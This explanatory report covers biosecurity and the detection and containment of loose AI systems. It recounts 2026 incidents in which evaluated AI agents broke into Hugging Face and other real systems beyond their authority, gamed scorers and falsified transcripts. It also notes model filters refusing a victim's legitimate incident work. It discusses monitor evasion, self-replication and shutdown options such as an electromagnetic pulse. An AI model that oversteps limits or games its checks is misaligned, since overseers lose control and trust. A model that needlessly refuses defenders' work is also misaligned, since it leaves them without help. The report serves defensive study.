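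Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible suppliers of synthetic DNA follow a shared screening protocol, but a competitor that skips it may win the order. Gammack's company, which sells synthetic DNA, wants the government to make screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for the same requirement in an open letter in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

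On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a partial screening requirement for synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy it from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, will have to block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

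The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost a year after its release. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models, they will have matched today's closed models by then. The policy also covers only buyers with federal funding, so it would not apply to a misaligned system posing as a private company. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening, and NTI wants a combined version that covers every supplier.

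王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports several biosecurity experts' reactions to the new American rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that the policy doesn't apply outside the United States. About 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, because those that want American customers may have to adopt American standards.

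*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of the funder Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the novice trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened and caught 90 percent of the dangerous orders they received, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would be caught 72 percent of the time, but one placed with a supplier known not to screen would never be caught. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

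AI makes screening both harder and easier. Comparing orders with known pathogens works less well if AI can design dangerous sequences that look unfamiliar. But a startup called Radical Numerics says its AI model can identify engineered pathogens as well as natural ones. Better software doesn't help if the supplier has no reason to use it.

### How fast an outbreak grows

If screening fails and somebody releases a disease, defenders have little time. Suppose cases double every three days. In 100 days they double about 33 times, and 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, so a single case could spread to everyone on Earth if nothing slowed it. Growth would slow as people became immune or avoided one another, but a vaccine that took 100 days would still not be enough by itself. Work on the vaccine would also start only after somebody noticed the disease. If there were 1,000 cases by then, the disease could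 reach everyone in about 70 more days at the same rate.

Whether an outbreak grows at all depends on how many people each case infects. If each case would infect R others without any defenses, and the defenses block a share b of transmission, then

people infected by each case = R × (1 − b)

The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which requires b to exceed 1 − 1/R. If each case would otherwise infect three others, the defenses have to block more than two-thirds of transmission. This holds for any pathogen, so defenders can stop a disease they can't yet treat or even identify. But their measures have to suit the way it spreads, since cleaning the air does little against a disease people catch from food.

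Blocking less than two-thirds of transmission still gains time. The table starts with 1,000 cases at detection and assumes that, without defenses, each case would infect three others and cases would double every three days. It does not account for immunity.

| Transmission blocked | People infected by each case | Change in cases | Current cases after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Double every 3 days | Everyone |
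| 25% | 2.25 | Double every 4 days | Everyone |
| 50% | 1.5 | Double every 8 days | About 5 million |
| 60% | 1.2 | Double every 18 days | About 46,000 |
| Two-thirds | 1 | No change | 1,000 |
| 75% | 0.75 | Halve every 11 days | About 2 |

A 100-day vaccine would come too late in the first two rows, but it could still protect most people if other measures had already blocked half of transmission. No single measure has to be very strong. If three measures each block 35 percent of the transmission that the others leave, each case infects about 0.8 others and the outbreak dies out. If they each block 30 percent, each case infects just over one other and the outbreak grows slowly.

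### Detecting an outbreak

If cases double every three days, noticing an outbreak a week earlier means facing about a fifth as many cases. Clinics notice a new disease when enough patients arrive with unusual symptoms, so they are slow to detect one that spreads before people feel ill, as the biological weapons in *AI 2027* do.

Wastewater can reveal an infection before anyone sees a doctor. Most wastewater programs test for particular diseases, so they would miss an unknown one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle detect a new disease. AI can search the resulting mass of data for sequences that look engineered or are becoming more common. But people still have to collect samples in enough places, confirm a suspicious result and decide whether to act on it. If a system raises a false alarm every month, officials will soon stop acting on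 its warnings.

Funding for this work is insecure. The US administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the national wastewater program from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Bengio and colleagues say that general-purpose AI may support early detection, but found little evidence on how well such measures work against risks from AI.

### Protective equipment

Protective equipment can work before anyone understands the disease, provided people have the equipment and know they need it. US workplace rules rate a properly fitted half-mask respirator as reducing the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters last much longer than disposable ones, so a country can store enough for its population in less space. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) includes such measures among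 possible preparations for the most challenging biological threats.

Respirators are valuable even if too few people wear them to stop an outbreak, because they can protect the workers who keep power, water and food supplies running. If those supplies failed, people who had avoided the disease might die anyway.

In March 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion disposable respirators in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1 percent of that. AI might help plan production and distribution in the next emergency, but it can't make a respirator fit or persuade someone to wear it all day. Stockpiling in advance solves the supply problem, but people still have to agree to wear the respirators.

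### Cleaning indoor air

Unlike masks, air cleaning can run all the time, so it can slow an outbreak that nobody has noticed. The simplest method is to replace or filter the air more often. If the air in a room is well mixed and nothing else removes the pathogen, going from one air change an hour to five reduces the pathogen's concentration to about a fifth. Since 2023, US health authorities have recommended aiming for at least five changes of clean air an hour.

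*Far-ultraviolet light*, usually with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, inactivates pathogens in the air but barely penetrates skin, so lamps can be on while people are in the room. In a 2022 experiment by Eadie and colleagues, five lamps in a room-sized chamber reduced live airborne bacteria by 98 percent. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can harm the lungs, so anyone installing them has to consider ventilation.

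Results in occupied buildings may be much weaker. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9 percent lower with the devices in use, a difference that could have been due to chance. Residents could still infect one another in rooms without devices. If 40 percent of transmission happens in treated rooms and the devices block 90 percent of it there, they block only 36 percent of all transmission. That is about half the reduction needed to stop a disease that infects three people per case.

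AI could help design cheaper lamps or work out which buildings to treat first, but people would still have to manufacture millions of devices, install them and convince building owners to pay for them. That work has to start before anyone has a dangerous AI system. Once installed, the devices would clean the air just as well if the misaligned AI were more capable, as long as it couldn't switch them off.

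### Vaccines and drugs

During the Covid-19 pandemic, designing a vaccine took much less time than getting one authorized. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine became the first fully tested Covid vaccine authorized in the West about 11 months after the code was published. The *100 Days Mission*, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a threat.

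AI could propose several vaccine designs at once and predict which are most likely to work. This would help most with a pathogen unlike any that scientists have studied. But the design step took only two days, so AI can save at most two days there. Most of the time went into trials, where researchers had to wait for participants' immune systems to respond and for enough participants to be exposed to the virus. Governments can shorten the wait by preparing trials in advance, or by accepting less evidence before they authorize a vaccine, which raises the chance of harming healthy people.

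Factories then have to make the doses, and people have to agree to take them. A year after that first authorization, more than two-fifths of the world's population had not received a dose. If cases were doubling every three days, a delay of even a few weeks between authorization and vaccination would allow many more infections than AI could prevent by speeding up the design.

In August 2025, the US health department announced that it was ending 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind of vaccine. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) urges Congress to restore mRNA funding and the Pentagon to prioritize manufacturing for biological defense. Its author contributed to the design of Moderna's vaccine and co-founded a group that promotes mRNA medicines. Those ties are a reason for caution about the proposal, but the point about manufacturing stands, since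 a design is of little use without a factory to produce it.

Drugs that work against many viruses could fill part of the gap, because governments can test and stockpile them before an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues list such drugs among the measures that would probably reduce biological risk whether or not AI was involved. But defenders can't be sure that any stockpiled drug will work against a new agent, so they still need to block transmission.

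### Mirror life

Scientists have argued that nobody should build *mirror bacteria* because defenses against them would be so inadequate. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria in a *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Immune systems recognize many bacteria by the shape of their molecules and might not respond properly to mirror versions. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom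 had hoped to create mirror life themselves, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

One objection is that mirror bacteria might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness and might be enough to live on. Nobody can safely settle this by releasing a mirror bacterium.

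Most of the defenses described above would do little against mirror bacteria. Blocking transmission between people ends an outbreak only if people are the source of new infections, and these bacteria could keep infecting people from soil or water. Masks and filters might protect some people indoors, but they can't protect forests or wheat fields.

A misaligned system would not obey a ban on mirror life, but the ban could still help contain it, because the system would have to do the research the ban had prevented, in laboratories where people might notice. Scientists have estimated that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. AI that speeds up biology could shorten that time, though it would still need people or robots to carry out the experiments.

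## Detecting a misaligned system in time

Defenders can clean the air or repair software without knowing whether a misaligned system exists, but they have to find one before they can shut it down. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems without authorization, and people took from a few days to more than two months to find out.

### Four things to find out

A defender has to learn that something is happening, that an AI is doing it, whose AI it is, and what the AI is trying to do. A company that knows only that somebody has broken in can still lock accounts and rebuild its computers. If it also knows that the intruder is an AI agent, it can expect attempts by many routes at once, at any hour. If it knows whose AI it is, it knows who can switch it off, and knowing the AI's aim helps it judge whether the AI will stop after finishing some task.

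"Whose AI" can mean the company that trained the model or whoever is running it, and these may be different. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, identifying it provides very little evidence about who is responsible.

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) divide the problem further, also asking whether an agent is staying within its authority and whether an incident is isolated or part of a larger campaign. They say researchers know almost nothing yet about what such agents look like to an outside observer.

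Defenders may only ever learn part of what they need to know about an attack. In May 2026, Google disrupted an attack by hackers who had used an AI model to find a previously unknown software flaw. Google said the model was most likely neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos, but didn't identify it, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who can see what

No single organization is well placed to answer all four questions.

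| Observer | Is something happening? | Is it an AI? | Whose is it? | What is it after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only if someone checks the logs | Yes | Yes, if it is the developer's own | Often, from the model's written reasoning |
| Victim | Yes, if its monitoring works | Often, from the speed and number of actions | Rarely | Partly, from what the intruder looks for |
| Computing provider | Sometimes, from unusual activity | Sometimes | It knows the account, but the name may be false | Rarely |
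| Outside evaluator | In its own tests, or when a developer invites it in | Yes | Yes | Often, with access to the transcripts |

A developer can see the most of an attack when the attackers use only its model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and Anthropic could follow the campaign across its targets because the agents ran on Claude. Other attackers later used both Claude and an OpenAI model against the Mexican government, so each company could see only part of the attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which splitting malicious programming work between two models raised the success rate to 43 percent, from 3 percent when the models worked separately. If attackers run open-weight models on their own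 computers, no model provider can see what they are doing.

Outside evaluators can find dangerous behavior before a victim does, as AISI did in July when agents acted without authorization in its own test. But they can find it only in the models and situations they test. A system that has already escaped will usually show up first on somebody's network or rented machines.

### The attack on Hugging Face

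The Hugging Face incident is the best documented of the year. In May, OpenAI was training new research models in an environment that was supposed to keep most agents apart and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first sent an unauthorized message to others on May 12. By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this activity around that time.

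On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about agents in an evaluation of hacking ability. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff decided it didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another alarm followed on July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to the service. It took the service offline, fixed the weakness it knew about, and resumed the evaluations on July 7, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

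Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders knew that something was happening and that OpenAI's own AI agents were doing it, but they did not understand how far the agents would go. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the messages between agents. The obstacle in this case was the staff's judgment, so more monitoring would have helped only if it had changed their decisions.

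The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face was the first to recognize this as an attack. It removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, and reported the incident to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. If somebody had accused OpenAI that day, it might have sincerely denied responsibility.

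On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about activity on OpenAI's own network that nobody had yet connected with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account with a third company. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing what they had.

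OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, so attribution took nine days from the start of the break-in. Finding out what the agents were after took much longer. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, work at its offices for a total of six days and gave them more than a thousand full transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on August 26, more than five weeks after the attribution. It reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

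Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, but they still tried to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, emphasizes the search for answers more. The attack gained the agents nothing. Most already had an answer the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had found it.

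A victim would have had trouble working this out, because someone who sees an intruder take credentials and private data will probably suspect spying or extortion. Hugging Face did find one reassuring clue, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Whenever the intruder gave a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result.

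OpenAI did not stop the attack while it was happening. By the morning of July 12, many agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the remaining agents had found little to help them fool the scorer. Meanwhile, Hugging Face was removing the intruders from its systems. Inside OpenAI's network, agents continued until the company began shutting down the evaluation on July 19.

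### Breaches that took longer to find

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, in response to OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three breaches, the earliest from April, so that one had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two victims the company had managed to reach had noticed anything. All three breaches happened in tests where the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

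The breaches ended in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's systems in four separate runs. In every run it eventually recognized that the systems were real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library of programs. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems.
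- An internal research model attacked a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own.

PyPI's response shows that defenders can sometimes act on very little information. Its software could recognize a malicious package without knowing who or what had written it. But no one learned from the removal that an AI model was breaking into other organizations. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed the transcripts.

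On June 18, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event. Google confirmed in September that it had a breach of its own in May. Axios reports that Meta has also said one or more of its models hacked real systems during testing.

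The table gives the dates for these incidents. Blank cells mark dates that are unknown.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Attribution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16, by Hugging Face | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | June 18 | August, by OpenAI | August | September 10, to the government |
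| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | July 24, by Anthropic | July 24 | July 27 to the victims it could reach, July 30 to the public |
| Google's breach | May | | | September |
| Meta's testing incidents | | | | By August 26 |

Whether these delays are short enough depends on what the system does in the meantime. If a loose system doubled its number of copies every week, one copy would become two or three in nine days and about 4,000 in 84 days. None of Anthropic's models tried to copy itself, so a long delay did less harm than it might have.

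The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, so an alarm at Hugging Face indirectly led to the discovery of victims who had raised no alarm themselves. Public disclosure can therefore help detect other incidents, because other developers learn from it what to search for. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had settled the matter privately, Anthropic's breaches might have stayed hidden for longer.

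Such cases are hard to find because they are rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the breaches. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would produce about 141 false alarms, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be real. Reviewers could read all 147 flagged transcripts in a few days, but if a company ran 141,000 tasks every day, its staff would soon be tempted to dismiss the alarms.

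### How much AI helped

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security data, and the models detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

However, some of the best models refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from a hacker preparing one. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

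This is a problem for the hope that careful developers' AI will defend everyone else. A filter that blocks attackers can also deny help to a victim who urgently needs it. In this case, an open-weight model, which is hard to contain if it is misaligned, was more useful to the defenders than better models were. The developers could give verified security teams fewer restrictions, but they would have to verify them in advance.

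OpenAI also had an AI system that could have helped, the automatic review system from its commercial products, but ran the tests without it to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident, OpenAI ran the system on records of the agents' behavior and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but flagging an action does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. In June, people saw a warning and decided to let the evaluation continue.

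### A system that hides

The agents in these incidents did little to hide from people. OpenAI's agents described their plans in their written reasoning and left messages where anyone with access to the service could have read them. A system trying to stay hidden would be harder to study afterwards.

Some agents did try to falsify their records, however. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, such as recording one command in place of another. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. They did not alter their written reasoning. But a system trying to deceive people could use the same skill, and the developer's logs would then be least reliable when they were most needed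 to detect it.

The agents also got hold of passwords and keys stored in OpenAI's internal systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 of these secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A system trying to hide its actions could have used those. Defenders can reduce this danger by keeping some records where the system can't reach them. If the victim is another company, its logs are useful because they don't change when an agent falsifies its own transcript.

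Hiding also slows the system down. The roughly 17,000 events recorded at Hugging Face from July 9 to July 13 averaged about 140 an hour, even if they were spread over the whole period. An intruder that could take only ten actions a day without standing out would need more than four years for 17,000 actions. However, most of the agents' actions failed, so a more capable system might need only a tenth as many, which would take less than six months. If it could also work from 20 places at once, it would need about nine days. Slowness therefore protects defenders only if they can limit the system's skill or the number of machines it uses, or if they spend the extra time hardening their own systems.

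Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect loose AI agents to blend in with the legitimate ones that companies increasingly use on their networks. They propose giving legitimate agents verifiable identities for dealing with critical infrastructure. A loose agent might steal such an identity, but if most legitimate agents carried one, an agent without one would attract attention. They also propose decoy systems built to attract AI attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so even a single quiet visit is suspicious. An agent that had learned to recognize decoys could avoid them, although it might also have to avoid some real targets.

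One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. This personal opinion would be correct if the next system either hid successfully or did irreversible damage before anyone understood what it was. People found several other breaches after July, which gave at least some further warning, but all of those with known dates had happened before July.

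### An owner who denies it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all count themselves among the careful developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied most of the information about their own cases. OpenAI brought Hugging Face the evidence that linked the attack to its agents, opened its transcripts to outsiders, and restricted access to the model responsible. Even with full access to its own computers, OpenAI found another version of that model still running on July 29, nine days after the attack was attributed to its agents. A careless developer might not keep or read its logs, and it could have commercial or legal reasons to say nothing.

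Without the owner's help, the victim would have to look for other evidence. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI by itself. But an owner could claim that somebody else had broken into the server and used it. Computing providers could trace payments and accounts, but some of those records would be in other countries, and a provider might require a court order to release them.

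Careful developers could narrow the list of suspects by searching their own records and reporting what they found. Suppose ten developers have models capable of an attack, and each is equally likely to be responsible. If eight of them search and find nothing, and their searches never miss a real case, the chance that each of the other two is responsible rises from 10 to 50 percent. If each search would miss a real case one time in ten, that chance rises to only about 36 percent. Anthropic's experience suggests that such misses could happen. If an open-weight model could have carried out the attack, the list would have to include everyone with enough computers to run it.

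Investigators would also have trouble determining the system's goals. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether the agents took steps to deceive people, whether they colluded, and whether something in their training caused the behavior. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators can't do most of this work without the developer's records, and an owner who denies involvement won't provide them.

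Blaming the wrong party for an attack could itself be dangerous. Bruce Schneier writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues found in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that participants in RAND's crisis exercises favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

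Governments that were already monitoring large AI projects would at least know where to start looking. Without such monitoring, defenders may have to act on the victim's evidence alone. That evidence often justifies expelling an intruder from the victim's network, but it much less often justifies shutting down someone else's data center.

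## Stopping a system that is already loose

A company that expels an intruder from its own network hasn't stopped it if copies are running somewhere else. Reactive containment has four aims, and defenders may achieve some of them without the others:

- *Cutting off computing power and money.* Cloud providers close the accounts that the system rents under false names, and banks freeze its payments.
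- *Removing copies.* The owners of infected computers find the copies and delete them.
- *Blocking harmful acts.* A DNA supplier refuses an order, or a power company disconnects its controls from the internet.
- *Outlasting the system.* Hospitals, banks and water companies keep working, from backups if necessary, while the other efforts continue.

In Karnofsky's sense, a system is contained as long as it does not cause a catastrophe. Defenders could therefore succeed without finding every copy, if the remaining copies could not multiply or do serious harm.

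### Why copying makes removal hard

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) cites METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) for scenarios in which an AI uses the internet to copy itself onto computers around the world and coordinate the copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a population of agents that keeps running after its original task has ended. The organization that deployed the original agent may believe it has retired the agent while copies remain active without oversight, and no one has the authority to shut them all down.

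Removal is a race between deletion and copying. If the number of copies doubles every T days and defenders delete a share r of them each day, then each day the number of copies changes by a factor of

2^(1/T) × (1 − r)

The number of copies shrinks only if defenders delete them faster than the system makes new ones. If copies double every week, defenders have to delete more than about 9 percent of them a day, and if copies double daily, more than half. Cutting off the system's money and computers makes this easier by slowing its growth. If copies take a month to double instead of a week, deleting just over 2 percent a day is enough.

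The formula holds only if defenders can keep up the same rate, but they will probably find the badly hidden copies first and then slow down. The copies can also grow back if defenders stop early. If defenders delete 99.9 percent of 10,000 copies, ten remain, and at one doubling a week there would be about 10,000 again after ten weeks. Defenders therefore also have to close the security holes the copies spread through.

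AI systems have become much better at the tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of these tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. The models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there.

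If a real attempt took five steps and each one independently worked 60 percent of the time, the attempt would succeed only 8 percent of the time. But a system that could try 30 times would have about a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once, unless a failed attempt exposed it.

Newer evidence covers the steps that the 2025 models had difficulty with. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that Palisade Research, an American group, has shown AI agents breaking into computers, copying themselves and using the copies to continue the attack. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. The tests used vulnerable computers, so the rate would be lower against well-defended ones, but many computers in use are badly defended.

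AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, and none of the Anthropic models that breached real companies in 2026 tried to copy itself. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use AI agents to automate familiar attacks. But a criminal could also deliberately release a self-copying agent, and arresting the criminal would not delete the copies.

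### Electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, asked what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world, or was about to, and that threatened an imminent catastrophe. He imagined a system that could affect the physical world and survive without people to maintain its machines. He considered only measures that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help, which ruled out local ones such as cutting power to particular data centers.

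One measure is to explode nuclear warheads in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion would create high voltages in wires on the ground, which can destroy the electronics attached to them. The aim would be to destroy the computers the AI runs on, or at least the power and communication lines they need. Few other measures, if any, would let one country affect so much of the world so quickly.

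The pulse from a single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but Vermeer estimates that it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and how long is unknown.

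Many of the AI's computers might survive even a strong electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would cause without setting one off.

The power grid is more exposed, because long wires pick up more of an electromagnetic pulse. Losing power might hurt the AI, but it would also hurt the people fighting it. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might leave it better off than its opponents. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launch for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If defenders know which data centers to disable, cutting power to those sites would do far less damage than a pulse.

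### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and for existing copies to work together, but people would have to delete those copies by some other means while it lasted. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

| What defenders would disable | Main obstacle | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing through the large networks that form the internet's backbone | Most of these networks are probably based outside the United States | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
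| The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses | Twelve organizations run its root servers, and saved copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| The exchange points and undersea cables that physically connect networks | There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables | Use satellites, private cables and connections within a country |

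Vermeer considers the domain name system easier to shut down, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But domain names exist because people can't remember long numeric addresses. Software can store those addresses and use them directly, so the shutdown might harm people more than the AI.

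Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting everything is impossible in any reasonable time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. That might slow the spread of a large model, since copying its weights requires moving a lot of data over a fast connection. It would do less to stop existing copies from exchanging short messages.

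Any of these shutdowns would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of power and water companies. People would also have to coordinate removing the copies without the internet. Vermeer thinks that disabling the routing or naming systems might be feasible for a while, but that a clever AI could probably work around it.

### AI that hunts AI

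Defenders might instead release AI tools against the loose system, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Both would have to break into computers that the rogue AI had taken over, so they would miss copies on machines it had secured against them. Digital vermin would also have to change themselves faster than the AI could learn to remove them, and they would slow down whatever else the infected computers were doing. Vermeer would prefer to build in an off switch, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without one, nobody could recall the defenders' own self-copying program.

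A hunter AI has to be capable and independent enough to defeat an adversary that adapts, yet it also has to be aligned or stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, since the restrictions that keep a hunter under control could also make it too slow or too cautious. But defenders could give the hunter entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from many different machines. The hope is that having most of the resources will be enough to win a fight over individual computers. If defenders can run a thousand times as many copies as the rogue AI can, their hunters may be able to win despite some restrictions.

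Vermeer thinks AI tools are the most likely of the three measures to work, but he calls them highly speculative. He suggests layering the measures, for instance by releasing the AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit the surviving copies, and using the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because, after a shutdown, the AI tools could reach only the copies on networks they had already entered.

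Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world, and that preventing such a spread is therefore paramount. His pessimism is well founded for measures that one country improvises in a crisis. It is much less justified for milder measures that many countries have prepared together, and he thinks coordinated local and national responses could be more promising than a single drastic act.

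### A simulated National Security Council

RAND has also studied how officials might choose among such measures. Smith and colleagues ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places over the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

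At the start, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players found out that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Their motives were unknown.

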